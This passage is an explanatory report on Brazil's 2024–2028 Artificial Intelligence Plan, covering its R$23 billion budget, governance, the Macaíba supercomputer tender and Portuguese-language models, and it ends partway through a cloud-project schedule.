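# Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan 2024–2028 (PBIA, "AI for the Good of All")

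## What the plan contains and who pays for it

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial, PBIA) is the federal government's programme for building, using and governing artificial intelligence from 2024 to 2028. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) coordinates it. Under the slogan "AI for the Good of All", the government announced about R$23 billion, roughly US$4 billion at the time, for a supercomputer, Portuguese language models, a government-run cloud, training courses, AI in public services and loans to companies. More than half of the money is credit. One line of industrial lending is larger than the amounts planned for infrastructure, training and public services combined.

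### Origins

MCTI adopted an earlier AI policy, the Brazilian AI Strategy (EBIA), by ministerial ordinance on 6 April 2021, according to the Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), the work plan for a Senate review of the country's AI policy. EBIA set out principles and priorities, and by 2023 the government had announced plans to revise it.

On 7 March 2024, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the National Science and Technology Council (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia) for a more concrete proposal. The council, made up of ministers, scientists and business representatives, advises the president. According to Jornal da Chapada's *Lula lança Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial na 5ª Conferência Nacional* (2024), he wanted a feasible AI policy that Brazil could show to the world and that was "genuinely Guarani", a reference to one of the country's indigenous peoples.

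A working group led by MCTI's executive secretariat spent four months drafting the plan. The resulting proposal, Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), reports that the group held six workshops with 300 participants and more than 30 bilateral meetings. The science council approved the text on 29 July 2024, according to Serpro, the federal data-processing company. MundoCoop reported that Lula received it the next day at the opening of the fifth National Conference on Science, Technology and Innovation.

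The final version took almost another year. It was out by 16 June 2025, the date of *Final Version* (2025), a notice from IIA-LNCC, the AI institute of the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. The final version is less useful than the 2024 proposal for holding the government to the plan. The proposal has a budget and a funding source for each of the 54 long-term actions, and usually a target with a date. MCTI's *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), the English edition of the final version, has only a description, a "challenge" and some "expected impacts" for each, although MCTI writes in the same document that every action comes with "specific and measurable objectives with defined deadlines".

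### Legal standing

MCTI calls the plan's final text "a reference document" and says that it will regularly update the lists of actions. The plan is not a law. Before the launch, Jornal da Chapada reported that Lula would sign a decree with the policy's guidelines, but the final text cites no decree that approves the plan. It does cite an ordinance for the drafting group and a decree for the committee that now oversees the plan.

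Any force the plan has comes from other official acts that draw on it. The most important concerns the National Fund for Scientific and Technological Development (FNDCT), the main federal research fund. MCTI director Hugo Valadares told the Chamber of Deputies in August 2025 that the government had written the plan into the fund's investment plan and created a new FNDCT programme for it, IA Brasil (*Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*). The Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services also invoked the PBIA when it approved its own AI strategy for 2025 to 2027 (*Resolução CGDSI/MGI nº 10, de 15 de setembro de 2025*). Such acts can bind the bodies that issue them. The plan itself is a reference document, so it gives no university or company a claim to money, and a later government could presumably drop it without asking Congress.

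Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is separate from the PBIA. It would regulate AI across the economy, giving developers and users duties that increase with a system's risk and giving rights to the people affected. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. In December 2025 Congress also had before it a presidential message that would create a Brazilian AI council and change some of the bill's provisions, according to IAB's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), a submission within the Brazilian bar institute. These proposals concern what people may do with AI and who supervises them, whereas the PBIA covers what the government finances, using a research fund, a development bank and ministry budgets that exist with or without the bill. The Senado Federal noted in mid-2025 that the executive was already carrying out both EBIA and the PBIA while the bill waited for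 the Chamber. The bill and the plan overlap only in the plan's smallest axis, which funds guides, studies and an observatory on AI governance, none of which needs a new law.

### Five axes and a list of quick projects

MCTI divides the plan into "immediate-impact actions" and "structuring actions", and groups the structuring actions into five axes. The figures below come from the July 2024 proposal, and MCTI kept all the amounts in the final text.

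| Part of the plan | Main contents | Planned, 2024–2028 | Share | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate-impact actions | Small projects with existing tools | R$435 million | 2% | 31 |
| Axis 1: infrastructure and AI development | Supercomputers, chips, Portuguese-language models, research | R$5.79 billion | 25% | 13 |
| Axis 2: diffusion and training | Scholarships, degree places, professional courses | R$1.15 billion | 5% | 8 |
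| Axis 3: public services | National cloud, government data, AI tools for agencies | R$1.76 billion | 8% | 19 |
| Axis 4: business innovation | Loans to industry, data centres, start-ups | R$13.79 billion | 60% | 9 |
| Axis 5: regulation and governance | Guides, transparency centre, AI observatory | R$103 million | 0.4% | 5 |

An immediate-impact action applies an existing tool, sometimes a commercial model, to one well-defined problem, ideally with results within a year. For example, the Health Ministry was to get R$2.5 million for a system that transcribes telemedicine consultations in the public health service, and the Foreign Ministry R$200,000 for a chatbot on the websites of 20 consulates. Some of these projects were well under way before the plan existed, including ten company projects that Finep, the agency that pays out FNDCT money, was already supporting. One of the ten is a 3D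 camera that estimates the weight of cattle. The structuring actions are meant to build capacity the country lacks, and MCTI expects their main results in the medium and long term.

The list of quick projects shrank from 31 in the proposal to 27 in the final text, but the budget stayed at R$435.04 million. The four dropped projects all belonged to Caixa Econômica Federal, a state-owned bank, and were mostly internal tools, such as a coding assistant for its programmers. The project figures in the proposal add up to the stated budget only if Caixa's four projects, at about R$126 million, are included. The remaining 27 come to about R$309 million. Apparently nobody recalculated the budget when the list changed, though the difference is tiny next to the plan's total of R$23 billion.

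The science council also named ten quick projects and eight structuring actions that had no source of funds yet. They included AI for reading medical images in federal university hospitals, a system to trace forest products, and retraining for workers who lose jobs to automation. These projects and actions have no assigned amounts and are not included in the R$23 billion.

### Why there are two totals

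Official material gives the plan's total as either R$23.03 billion or R$23.23 billion, and both figures appear in the slides that Valadares presented in August 2025. The difference comes from Axis 3, the only line that changed from 2024. Its budget rose from R$1.76 billion to R$1.96 billion, while its number of actions fell from 19 to 13.

The most likely explanation is that officials revised the public-services axis but did not update the rest of the material. In an April 2025 budget table on gov.br, the federal government's portal, they had marked 17 of the axis's 19 actions "em revisão" (under revision). Four months later, Valadares showed the axis with two programmes instead of three. But his slide on funding sources still had the old total, and he still spoke of 54 structuring actions, although the new count would be 48. He also changed the period above the higher total to 2025–2029.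 On another slide he put Axis 4 at R$14.7 billion, but its two programmes add up to R$13.8 billion there, so this looks like a mistake. R$23.03 billion remains the better figure to use because it is in the final text and is the only one with a breakdown by source.

### Where the money comes from

That breakdown dates from the July 2024 proposal, and Valadares repeated it unchanged a year later.

| Source | R$ billion | Share |
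| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit (FNDCT loans through Finep, the development bank BNDES, others) | 12.72 | 55% |
| Non-reimbursable FNDCT funds | 5.57 | 24% |
| Annual federal budget, apart from FNDCT grants | 2.90 | 13% |
| Private sector | 1.06 | 5% |
| State companies | 0.43 | 2% |
| Other | 0.36 | 2% |

FNDCT appears twice because the fund makes both loans and grants. The grants are officially called "non-reimbursable". Grants and budget money together come to R$8.47 billion, about 37% of the total. This is the federal money that would not be repaid, and it averages R$1.7 billion a year over five years.

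Two items in Axis 4 account for R$11.4 billion, or about 90% of all the credit. The larger is Action 48, "AI solutions for the missions" of Nova Indústria Brasil, the industrial policy that the government launched in 2024. The policy's six missions range from farm supply chains and health to defence. The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia allocated R$9.1 billion to Action 48, two fifths of the whole plan, which FNDCT and BNDES are to lend to at least 500 AI projects by 2028. The other item is R$2.3 billion in loans for national data centres.

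Action 48 directs part of the money in two industrial policy programmes, Plano Mais Produção and Mais Inovação, towards AI rather than setting up a new fund. Some of the R$9.1 billion would therefore probably have reached Brazilian industry anyway, perhaps even for the same projects. The proposal contains no estimate of how much of the money is additional, so we cannot tell from the headline figure how much the plan adds to Brazilian spending on AI.

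Unlike the loans, the grants go mainly to Axis 1. The April 2025 table on gov.br lists the FNDCT grant share of each action, and these shares total R$5.78 billion, slightly more than in 2024. Axis 1 receives R$3.98 billion of that, including R$1.8 billion for the supercomputer, and business innovation receives R$1.14 billion. In practice, the PBIA is close to being two programmes, one that funds research and infrastructure through grants and a much larger one that lends to companies.

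### What the R$23 billion commits the state to

The plan's total funding figure means little by itself. It is a forecast of what several lenders, funds, ministries and companies might contribute over five years, and each part becomes a firm commitment in a different way.

Credit is paid out only when a company applies, passes the lender's checks and signs a contract. If too few companies want to borrow for AI, the money can stay unlent without anyone breaking a promise. If they do borrow, the cost to the state is any interest-rate subsidy plus the loans that go bad, which should be far less than R$12.72 billion. FNDCT grants are closer to ordinary public spending, but they also have to be included in the fund's investment plan each year. In August 2025 Valadares still listed the national AI software stack, the Portuguese-language models and several other actions as waiting for that year's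 plan. A footnote in the 2024 proposal describes the R$2.90 billion in budget money as a projection, "pending confirmation" in each year's budget. The government can only hope to attract the R$1.06 billion in private money.

The proposal's funding categories are also inconsistent. It says the R$1 billion for the national cloud comes from Serpro and Dataprev, both state companies, but lists only R$0.43 billion from state companies in total. Some of the cloud money must be under another heading, probably the annual budget.

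This matters when comparing the plan with those of other countries, as the science council did. Its proposal opened with a survey of "public investments in AI", including R$14 billion for France up to 2030 and R$18 billion for the United Kingdom over ten years. R$23 billion is more than either of those totals, but R$8.47 billion is less than both. Which figure is the fair comparison depends on how much credit and private money the foreign totals include, and the proposal does not break them down.

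### Who answers for the plan

The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia had proposed three levels of management. A superior council, with seats for the presidency, ministries, business, universities and civil society, would set the guidelines. An executive committee with similar membership would run the plan, and five thematic chambers, one for each axis, would monitor its execution. The proposal also included regular published reports on progress and impact.

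The government chose a simpler arrangement. The final text puts the plan under the coordination of the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transformation (CIT Digital), created by Decree 12.308 of 11 December 2024. MCTI describes the committee as "consultative". It advises the president on digital policy, and all its members represent the federal government. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Resolution establishing Working Group for management of Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), CIT Digital's executive committee adopted a resolution on 8 May 2025, in force from 12 May, that set up a working group to manage the PBIA.

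MCTI leads the group. Valadares listed 14 other members: nine ministries and presidential offices, and five funding bodies, including Finep and BNDES. Universities, companies and civil society have no seats of their own, although "participatory governance" is one of the plan's ten premises. The Health Ministry is also missing, even though it is responsible for seven of the immediate-impact actions.

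The group must monitor the plan's execution, propose adjustments where needed and draw up a work plan every year. It must also report on execution each year to CIT Digital's executive committee and to the science council. That report is the plan's main instrument of accountability, but both recipients are advisory bodies, and the duty as Valadares described it does not include publication. The group's listed tasks also give it no control over money. If BNDES lends less than planned, or a ministry cuts its AI budget, the group can report the shortfall and suggest a change to the plan, but whoever holds the funds decides.

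## The supercomputers and the dependence on foreign suppliers

The supercomputer accounts for almost a third of the plan's grant money. In 2024 the science council wanted a machine among the five most powerful in the world. By August 2026 the government was promising one in the top ten, but in early December it still had no contract for the machine. The only new capacity in operation is an extension to an older machine.

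### Santos Dumont

That older machine is Santos Dumont, which the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) runs in Petrópolis, Rio de Janeiro state. In March 2024 LNCC signed a US$19.4 million contract with Eviden, part of the French group Atos, to add 17 petaflops (17 million billion calculations per second), according to LNCC's *Expansão do Supercomputador Santos Dumont*. In July 2025, Atos' *Santos Dumont, LNCC supercomputer, receives fourfold upgrade* (2025) presented the upgrade as the first step of the PBIA. But LNCC signed the contract four months before the government launched the plan, so the decision owes little to the plan.

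The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If adding 17 petaflops quadrupled the machine's capacity, the new total should be about 23, but the press reported 27 in August 2026, perhaps because the final configuration was larger than the contract specified. As is usual in Brazilian scientific computing, a European company assembled the system around technology from the American firms Nvidia, Intel and AMD.

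### The August 2026 package

On 20 August 2026 Lula announced two much larger projects. *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026), published by the state news agency, Agência Brasil, gives the main terms.

| | Macaíba, Rio Grande do Norte | Rio de Janeiro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public cost | About R$1 billion | R$1.276 billion over five years |
| Brazilian institution | LNCC | National Education and Research Network (RNP) |
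| Supplier | To be chosen by tender | Huawei and iFlytek |
| Announced capacity | 7,200 petaflops | No figure |
| Announced date | End of 2027 | Operations start in July 2027 |

The research fund FNDCT pays for the Macaíba machine, which is for companies, universities and governments that want to train models or do research. It would stand in a science park of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, near Natal. The government chose the Northeast because it wanted to reduce regional inequality in technology and because renewable energy is plentiful there.

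The Rio project agreement provides for computing capacity, technology transfer, joint research, training, a "sovereign" software stack and a national language model. Huawei makes AI chips and servers, and iFlytek is a Chinese company known for speech and language software. A month before the agreement, Brazil also signed the founding document of a Chinese-backed AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

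Press reports put the whole package at R$2.2 billion, R$2.3 billion or R$2.5 billion. The two lower figures look like different roundings of the same sum. The tender's estimate of R$959 million plus R$1.276 billion comes to R$2.235 billion, which fits the R$2.2 billion that the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026) reported. Using "just over R$1 billion" for the Macaíba machine instead gives about R$2.3 billion. R$2.5 billion is too much for the two projects alone, so it would have to include something else, perhaps the chip or cloud work announced at the same event.

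### What 7,200 petaflops means

A petaflop figure means little without the numerical precision, because AI chips run much faster when they store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits than in the 64 bits that many scientific simulations need. The announcement did not give the precision, and the tender does not clarify it. FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026), the technical specification from the foundation that is buying the machine for the LNCC, requires chips that support 16-bit calculation, calls 4-bit and 64-bit support "desirable", and sets no petaflop target.

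However, the specification limits the whole machine, including storage and networking, to 3 megawatts, which narrows the possibilities. The table gives a rough test using Nvidia's B200, a common AI accelerator of the 2025 generation. Its figures are based on the chip's approximate rated speed, without the doubling that Nvidia sometimes advertises for data with many zeros, and on an assumed power draw of about 14 kilowatts for a server with eight chips.

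| Precision | Petaflops per chip | Chips needed for 7,200 petaflops | Power for the servers alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 2.25 | 3,200 | 5.7 MW |
| 8-bit | 4.5 | 1,600 | 2.9 MW |
| 4-bit | 9 | 800 | 1.4 MW |

If the 7,200 petaflops were measured at 16 bits, the machine would need nearly twice the power allowed. At 8 bits it would barely stay within the limit, with almost no power left for storage. The figure is therefore probably for 8-bit or 4-bit calculations, and the machine would have roughly 800 to 1,600 accelerators of this kind. A newer chip would change these estimates.

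This makes the comparison with Santos Dumont misleading. On paper the new machine is 267 times as powerful, but Santos Dumont's 27 petaflops is almost certainly a 64-bit figure. At 64 bits, 1,600 B200s would deliver only about 60 petaflops, a little more than twice Santos Dumont's figure. FACC does not require any 64-bit capacity, and some newer AI chips have almost none, so a climate or physics group might get very little out of the new machine.

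Science minister Luciana Santos said the machine would be among the ten most powerful on the planet. Lusa reported the claim more narrowly, as the top ten for AI processing capacity. Neither version comes with a list to check it against. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public machine that opened in 2025, has more than 5,000 accelerators and an advertised low-precision speed of about 21,000 petaflops. Private companies run clusters with over 100,000 accelerators. A machine with 1,600 accelerators would not come close to a world top ten that included these systems, though it might reach the top ten of some narrower category.

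The machine would still be large for Brazil. The Next Platform's *Brazil Lays The Hardware Foundation For Its AI Ambitions* estimated that Brazil would need just under 400 petaflops at 64 bits, or roughly 3,200 at 8 bits, across all public and private sites to match the United States and China relative to the size of its economy. If the 7,200 petaflops are an 8-bit figure, Macaíba alone would have more than double the 8-bit estimate.

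### The tender

FACC and the LNCC signed the specification on 19 August 2026, the day before Lula's announcement. They estimated the price at R$959 million, a little over half of the plan's R$1.8 billion for the supercomputer. A single company must supply the accelerators, 50 petabytes of storage, networking, software, installation, training and at least five years of warranty and support. The tender bans consortia, according to *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (Queiroz, 2026). The ban makes one firm answerable for the result, but it may shut out bidders that would need to combine their skills.

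Bidders compete mainly on speed. Under the original rules, standard tests of training, inference (running a finished model), energy efficiency and storage made up 80% of the technical score. The delivery date counted for 15% and hours of expert mentoring for 5%. The best bidder on each test gets full marks and the others get a proportion. FACC set no minimum for the AI speed tests, so the winner does not have to reach 7,200 petaflops. It does have to deliver what it promised in its bid, repeat the tests on site and maintain that performance during the warranty.

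The technical score originally counted for 70% of the final score and price for 30%. FACC then issued a correction that kept the 70%, gave 20% to national production and cut price to 10%. If two bidders had equal technical scores and bid R$959 million and R$800 million, the lower bid would gain 5 points out of 100 under the old rule and less than 2 under the new one. National production is worth up to 20 points. If a bidder gets either all of those points or none, a company without them could not catch up on price, however large its discount. At the same price, it would need a technical score 29 points higher than its rival's.

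The correction also moved the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November. On 29 October FACC cancelled the November session and ordered a consolidated version of the technical specifications, as Queiroz (2026) reported in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*. Bidders will have 35 working days after republication to submit proposals.

Queiroz found that parts of the tender notice still gave price a weight of 30%, and that the correction did not clearly explain how proof of national production would be scored. The correction also stated that the first six technical criteria added up to 80%, but they add up to 75%. The specification sets the performance guarantee at 10% of the contract value, about R$96 million, while the draft contract sets it at 5%.

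The original specification has a more basic inconsistency. One section bases the technical score on energy, measured by words generated per watt and electricity used to train a model, but the scoring table rewards raw speed and gives energy efficiency only 10% of the points. A small, efficient machine could win under the first method and lose badly under the second. A losing bidder would have had good grounds for an appeal, so the suspension was probably sensible, even if embarrassing.

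The supplier receives about R$320 million at signing, the same amount at final acceptance and the same again 12 months later. The first payment leaves the fund before any equipment arrives. To get it, the supplier must provide a guarantee for the full amount, Queiroz reported. The supplier also carries a risk, because FACC can suspend payment if Finep stops financing the project for any reason.

### When the machine could be running

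The press had not reported any republication by early December 2026. Even if FACC had published the new documents on Monday 7 December, 35 working days would have run until about 27 January 2027. FACC would then have had to evaluate the bids, hear appeals and negotiate.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that the contract will be signed on 1 April 2027, though nobody has announced that date. The specification allows up to 520 days for delivery, so the deadline would be 2 September 2028. Commissioning and acceptance tests may take additional time, because one clause applies the 520 days to delivery alone, while the scoring table counts delivery and commissioning together. Final acceptance comes 30 days after provisional acceptance. On this timetable, researchers would probably get full use of the machine in late 2028 or early 2029, around the end of the plan's period.

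A faster supplier could deliver sooner. The original scoring table gave points for delivery time only to suppliers that needed 360 days or less, and a supplier that started on 1 April 2027 and took 360 days would finish in late March 2028. To meet the government's date of the end of 2027, it would have to finish in 274 days. That date was already optimistic in August, because even if FACC had opened bids on 8 October and signed in mid-December, only a supplier that met the 360-day target would have finished in 2027.

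The funding should remain available through a delay of this size. FACC's agreement with Finep covers R$960 million and runs until August 2030. For the last payment to fall within that period, final acceptance has to happen by August 2029, almost a year after the September 2028 delivery date.

If the Rio project keeps to its schedule, it will start more than a year before Macaíba. Brazil would then obtain the PBIA's own first large machine through an agreement with two Chinese companies, while the equipment from the open tender had yet to arrive.

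### What Lula's re-election changes

Before the vote, the main worry was that a new president would drop the project, a risk that The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026) raised on 6 October. Lula's opponent in the run-off, Flávio Bolsonaro, had taken no clear position on the purchase in his programme. Queiroz thought bidders might raise their prices to cover the risk of delays or changed priorities, but had no evidence that any had.

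Lula won re-election on 25 October. His new term runs until January 2031, long enough for delivery, acceptance and all three payments, even on the slow timetable above. Bidders can now expect the government that announced the machine to be in office when it pays for it, which should help the tender. His win also makes it harder to blame politics for further delay. FACC suspended the process four days after the election, giving a technical reason.

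The result does not guarantee the money, because payments still depend on Finep and on FNDCT's yearly investment plan. Lula will also face a less friendly Congress, since the far right made major gains in the October elections, according to The Brazilian Report.

### How much control Brazil would gain

The government justifies the purchase largely by sovereignty. Santos said that 60% of the processing of "Brazilian intelligence" takes place abroad and that Brazil could now do it at home. A machine in Macaíba would help with that, since Brazilian institutions would decide who uses it and would not have to rent capacity from a foreign cloud company. It is less clear whether Brazil could keep the machine running, repair it and replace it without foreign consent.

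Some of the contract terms would give Brazil real control. FACC forbids the supplier to send usage data outside or update the system remotely without permission. Brazil gets a permanent licence for the essential software. Users must be able to move models trained on the machine to other companies' hardware, and bidders that cannot offer this are disqualified. The supplier must train 40 engineers to run the system and support the training of at least 1,000 AI specialists in three years, although Santos spoke of 5,000 people in five years.

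The points for national production do much less. They make up a fifth of the final score, yet they hardly address the dependence on foreign suppliers that the government says it wants to reduce. A company earns them by showing that its servers meet the Basic Production Process, a set of manufacturing steps that a firm must carry out in Brazil to qualify for tax incentives. As Queiroz points out, this does not mean that Brazil controls the design of the accelerators or makes all the components. A factory could assemble the servers in Brazil around chips designed in California or Shenzhen. That would bring jobs and some skill in assembly and repair, but it would not help if the chip's designer, or the designer's government, cut off supplies.

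The software requirements may even reinforce Nvidia's position. FACC accepts open and proprietary systems and asks for alternatives to CUDA, the Nvidia software that much AI code relies on. But most of its named examples of software for accelerators are Nvidia products, including CUDA itself. Rivals face a bigger burden than Nvidia because they must prove that any equivalent they offer works with everything else and performs at least as well, or be disqualified.

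Before the machine arrives, the supplier must lend Brazil at least 5% of the promised capacity, which would be 80 of 1,600 accelerators, so that teams can start training language models early. The correction gave the supplier 180 days instead of 90 to provide this capacity and allowed it to be hosted remotely, including in clouds and at the manufacturer's own sites. If the contract is signed in April 2027, this arrangement could start in late September 2027 and last a year or more. Queiroz found no clear requirement that the loaned computers be in Brazil. Work on national models, possibly with government data, could therefore begin on computers abroad. The ban on unauthorised data transfers would presumably still apply, but the hardware would be under another country's laws. FACC could easily fix this by adding one sentence to the new tender documents.

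The government responds to the wider objection by saying that using several suppliers keeps Brazil from depending on any one of them. This is a reasonable answer for a country that cannot make advanced chips. If American export rules stopped deliveries to one site, a Chinese system in Rio would still run, and the other site would still run if Chinese deliveries stopped. Having two suppliers could also help Brazil negotiate better terms for its next purchase.

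But each site would still depend on its own supplier for parts, repairs and low-level software. A finished model is fairly easy to move from one system to another, but moving the code that trains it can take months. Two systems also require two sets of specialists, and Brazil is short of them. Both new machines could still come from the same company, because nothing in the tender's August specification prevents Huawei from bidding for Macaíba as well.

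### The RISC-V chip project

The chip-design part of the August announcement is a project based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. An instruction set defines the commands a processor understands. Companies such as Arm charge for the use of theirs, but anyone can design a RISC-V chip without paying a licence fee or asking permission. The Eldorado Institute, a research centre in Campinas, will lead the work with partners in Barcelona. Vilela reported that the effort involves about 70 countries and should take 10 to 15 years.

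Bidders in the Macaíba tender must propose a plan for cooperation on RISC-V, including exchanges that place Brazilian designers in the supplier's leading institutions.

An open instruction set removes only one kind of dependence. Brazil would still need to design a competitive accelerator, write the software for it and find a factory to make it, and only a few companies, none of them in Brazil, can produce the most advanced chips. It would also come too late to help with the current purchases. Ten to 15 years from 2026 is 2036 to 2041, but the warranty on a machine accepted in late 2028 would end in late 2033, so Brazil will probably have to buy Macaíba's successor abroad too.

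## Portuguese-language models, the national cloud and AI in public services

The plan's computers will be of little use without models to train on them and agencies able to use the results. By early December 2026 Brazil had several Portuguese-language models, but the PBIA had apparently funded none of them. The "Brazilian Cloud" was still at the study stage, and no one had published measurements of how well the planned public services worked.

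### What the plan promised

The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia assigned R$1.1 billion to Action 9, "AI based on national data". The action was meant to produce a "robust" large language model for Portuguese within 12 months and more curated Brazilian datasets for training. According to the April 2025 table on gov.br, R$500 million of the R$1.1 billion was to come from FNDCT grants and the rest from loans and private money. Action 8 had a further R$293 million for a complete national software stack, also due within 12 months. By August 2025 both deadlines had passed, and both actions were still waiting for FNDCT money.

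The council wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers, reduce bias and reflect Brazil's cultural and linguistic diversity. A model trained mostly on English text may lack information about Brazilian benefits law or regional speech. A ministry may also be unwilling to send health records to a company abroad.

### From text to a usable model

Developers start with a corpus, a very large collection of text. They typically gather web pages, keep those in Portuguese and remove duplicates and poor-quality material. The largest open Portuguese corpus is probably Aurora-PT, which Silva, Costa and colleagues (2026) described in *NorBERTo*. It has 331 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. SoberanIA, a project of the state of Piauí, has published a corpus of 139 billion tokens (669 gigabytes), which *Jabuticaba* also describes as the most extensive in Portuguese.

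The two token counts are not directly comparable because Aurora-PT's count uses the vocabulary of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model designed for English, which cuts Portuguese into shorter pieces. Assuming three bytes per piece, Aurora-PT would be about 1.5 times the size of Jabuticaba, not the 2.4 times calculated from the token counts. Both are small compared with the tens of trillions of tokens used to train leading open models.

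The Jabuticaba corpus licence allows commercial use, but it cannot grant rights that belong to the original writers. The AI bill that the Senate passed would make commercial developers pay for copyrighted works used in training. If the Chamber keeps that rule, laws and court decisions will become more attractive as training material, since Brazilian copyright does not cover them. Developers would still have to deal with the personal data in court files.

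Once they have the text, developers can train a model from scratch or continue training an existing open one. Continuing is usually much cheaper because the model already has general abilities. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) did both in *Tucano 2 Cool*. To adapt an existing model, they gave it a new vocabulary and trained it further on Portuguese-language data. They then trained the models to follow instructions, write code, use tools and reason step by step. Gaia, which its developers presented at a Google event in June 2025, is a Brazilian adaptation of Google's Gemma 3.

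Models have to be tested in Brazilian Portuguese, preferably with questions that were not translated from English. *MTEB-BR* (2026) evaluates embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a search system can find passages with a similar meaning. Its 22 tasks come from Brazilian sources such as legal, medical and tax texts. Among 55 models that also appear on an international multilingual leaderboard, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.75, and one model ranked third on the international list but 49th on the Brazilian one. An agency that chose its search model from the international list could therefore have picked one that performs poorly on Brazilian texts.

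The last step, deployment, can start on modest equipment. In September 2024 Ipea, a federal economic research institute, moved graphics cards from its workstations to its data centre. The cards had 8 gigabytes of memory each, enough for first experiments with models of up to about 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Ipea now has dedicated AI servers and does not send sensitive data to outside companies.

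### Which models exist and who paid

| Model | Maker | Size | Training text | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tucano 2 | Project Polyglot, University of Bonn | 0.5 to 3.7 billion parameters | GigaVerbo-v2 and synthetic text | German federal and state ministries |
| Sabiá-4 family | Maritaca AI | Unclear | Unclear | A private company, as a commercial product |
| Lumi | Federal University of Goiás | 4 billion parameters | Unclear | Unclear |
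| SoberanIA | Piauí state government | Unclear | Probably Jabuticaba | A state programme |

Tucano 2 is the most open of these. Corrêa and colleagues released the models, data, training recipes, logs and source code, so a Brazilian ministry could reproduce the work. German taxpayers financed it, which reflects slightly poorly on the PBIA.

The Federal University of Goiás released Lumi on 28 October 2026. Jornal 24 Horas' *Lumi* (2026) reported that organisations can run it on affordable equipment because it is small. Del Carmen (2026) wrote in *Startups* that companies can adapt it with their own data.

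SoberanIA is the closest to what the plan describes, but it is a project of the Piauí state government. MCTI, the management ministry and LNCC's AI institute visited it in April 2025 to establish what IIA-LNCC called "strategic connections". The project aimed to build a platform entirely in Portuguese for areas including health, education and security. It won a national prize in 2026, as Meio News reported in *Governo do Piauí conquista prêmio nacional de IA com o programa SoberanIA* (2026), and its team presented the model at a technology fair that November. The visit does not show that the project received federal funding, and the prize and presentation do not show how well the model works. So far, outsiders can use the corpus more easily than any other part of the project.

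There is no sign that Action 9 money reached any of the four. The clearest route to a model under the plan is now the Rio project with Huawei and iFlytek. The project's computers will be used mainly to develop national language models, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026). The project is due to start in July 2027, two years after the original deadline for the model.

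### Does Brazil need its own model?

The obvious objection is that foreign models already handle Portuguese very well. *CAPITU* (2026), a test by Maritaca and the legal-information company Jusbrasil, provides some of the best recent evidence. Its tasks are based on eight classics of Brazilian literature and include rules that a program can check, such as using words that end in "-inho". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 98.5%, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

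Maritaca's small model, Sabiazinho-4, scored 87.0% at a cost of US$0.13, while Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 73.5% at US$1.12. The Brazilian model did better for about a ninth of the cost, which matters to an agency with millions of documents. But Maritaca helped write the test, and the test measures how well models follow formal rules, not whether they know how the public health service works.

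The result fits an earlier one. *Sabiá-2* (Almeida, Abonizio and colleagues, 2024) found that Maritaca's Sabiá-2 Medium matched or beat GPT-4 in 23 of 64 Brazilian exams at a tenth of the price per token, but needed to improve in mathematics and coding. Specialisation seems to offer good value for money rather than the best performance.

Language is therefore a fairly weak reason for Brazil to build its own model, and control is a better one. However, Brazil can get much of that control by running any open model on Brazilian servers, because the foreign developer cannot see the data or take back a file that Serpro has already downloaded. If Brazil relied on foreign models, it would still have no say over the training data and no guarantee that the next version would be open. It would also have fewer engineers who know how to build a model.

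These are good reasons to spend money on datasets, tests and adaptation, but much weaker reasons to try to build models from scratch that match the largest foreign ones. For independent testing, the government could start with PoETa v2, a set of more than 40 Portuguese tasks on which Almeida, Pires and colleagues (2025) compared over 20 models.

The government already seems to be taking the cheaper route. Management minister Esther Dweck said it uses open models for its AI tools (Nassif, 2026, *Exclusivo*). The main developer is CPQD, a telecommunications research centre formerly part of the state company Telebrás. A Brazilian system already combines several open models and picks or tunes the most suitable for each task.

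### Three clouds with similar names

| Name | What it is | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government Cloud | Serpro's service, which uses foreign companies' technology | In operation |
| Sovereign Cloud (Action 27) | The plan's R$1 billion line for a cloud run only by public bodies or state companies | Classified data due to move by 2027; progress unclear |
| Brazilian Cloud | A new platform that Serpro would develop with Brazilian partners | Studies under way |

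In 2023, before the plan existed, the government ordered agencies to move sensitive or classified data from public clouds to state companies, Nassif reported. It then asked large technology firms to install their equipment inside facilities of Dataprev, the state company that handles social security data. Huawei agreed readily, which put pressure on the others. Dweck said American companies became more flexible after Donald Trump took office, partly because they feared losing foreign markets.

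The government presented the Brazilian Cloud in August 2026 as infrastructure for storing information and developing AI, as Strickland and Borges (2026) reported in *Governo avança na criação da 'nuvem brasileira'*. The announcement was based on a cooperation agreement between the Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services (MGI), Serpro and the industrial development agency ABDI. BNDES joined as an adviser on industry and investment needs.

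The agreement that MGI (2026) published commits the parties to very little. It lasts 24 months and transfers no money, BNDES does not promise a loan, and any party can leave with 30 days' notice. The parties will build the platform only if the studies show that it is viable and they then decide to go ahead.

If every step takes the maximum time allowed from the last signature on 20 August 2026, the schedule is as follows:

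- ABDI finishes consulting the market by 20 October 2026, and MGI finishes measuring federal demand by 20 November.
- ABDI delivers its diagnosis by 20 January 2027.
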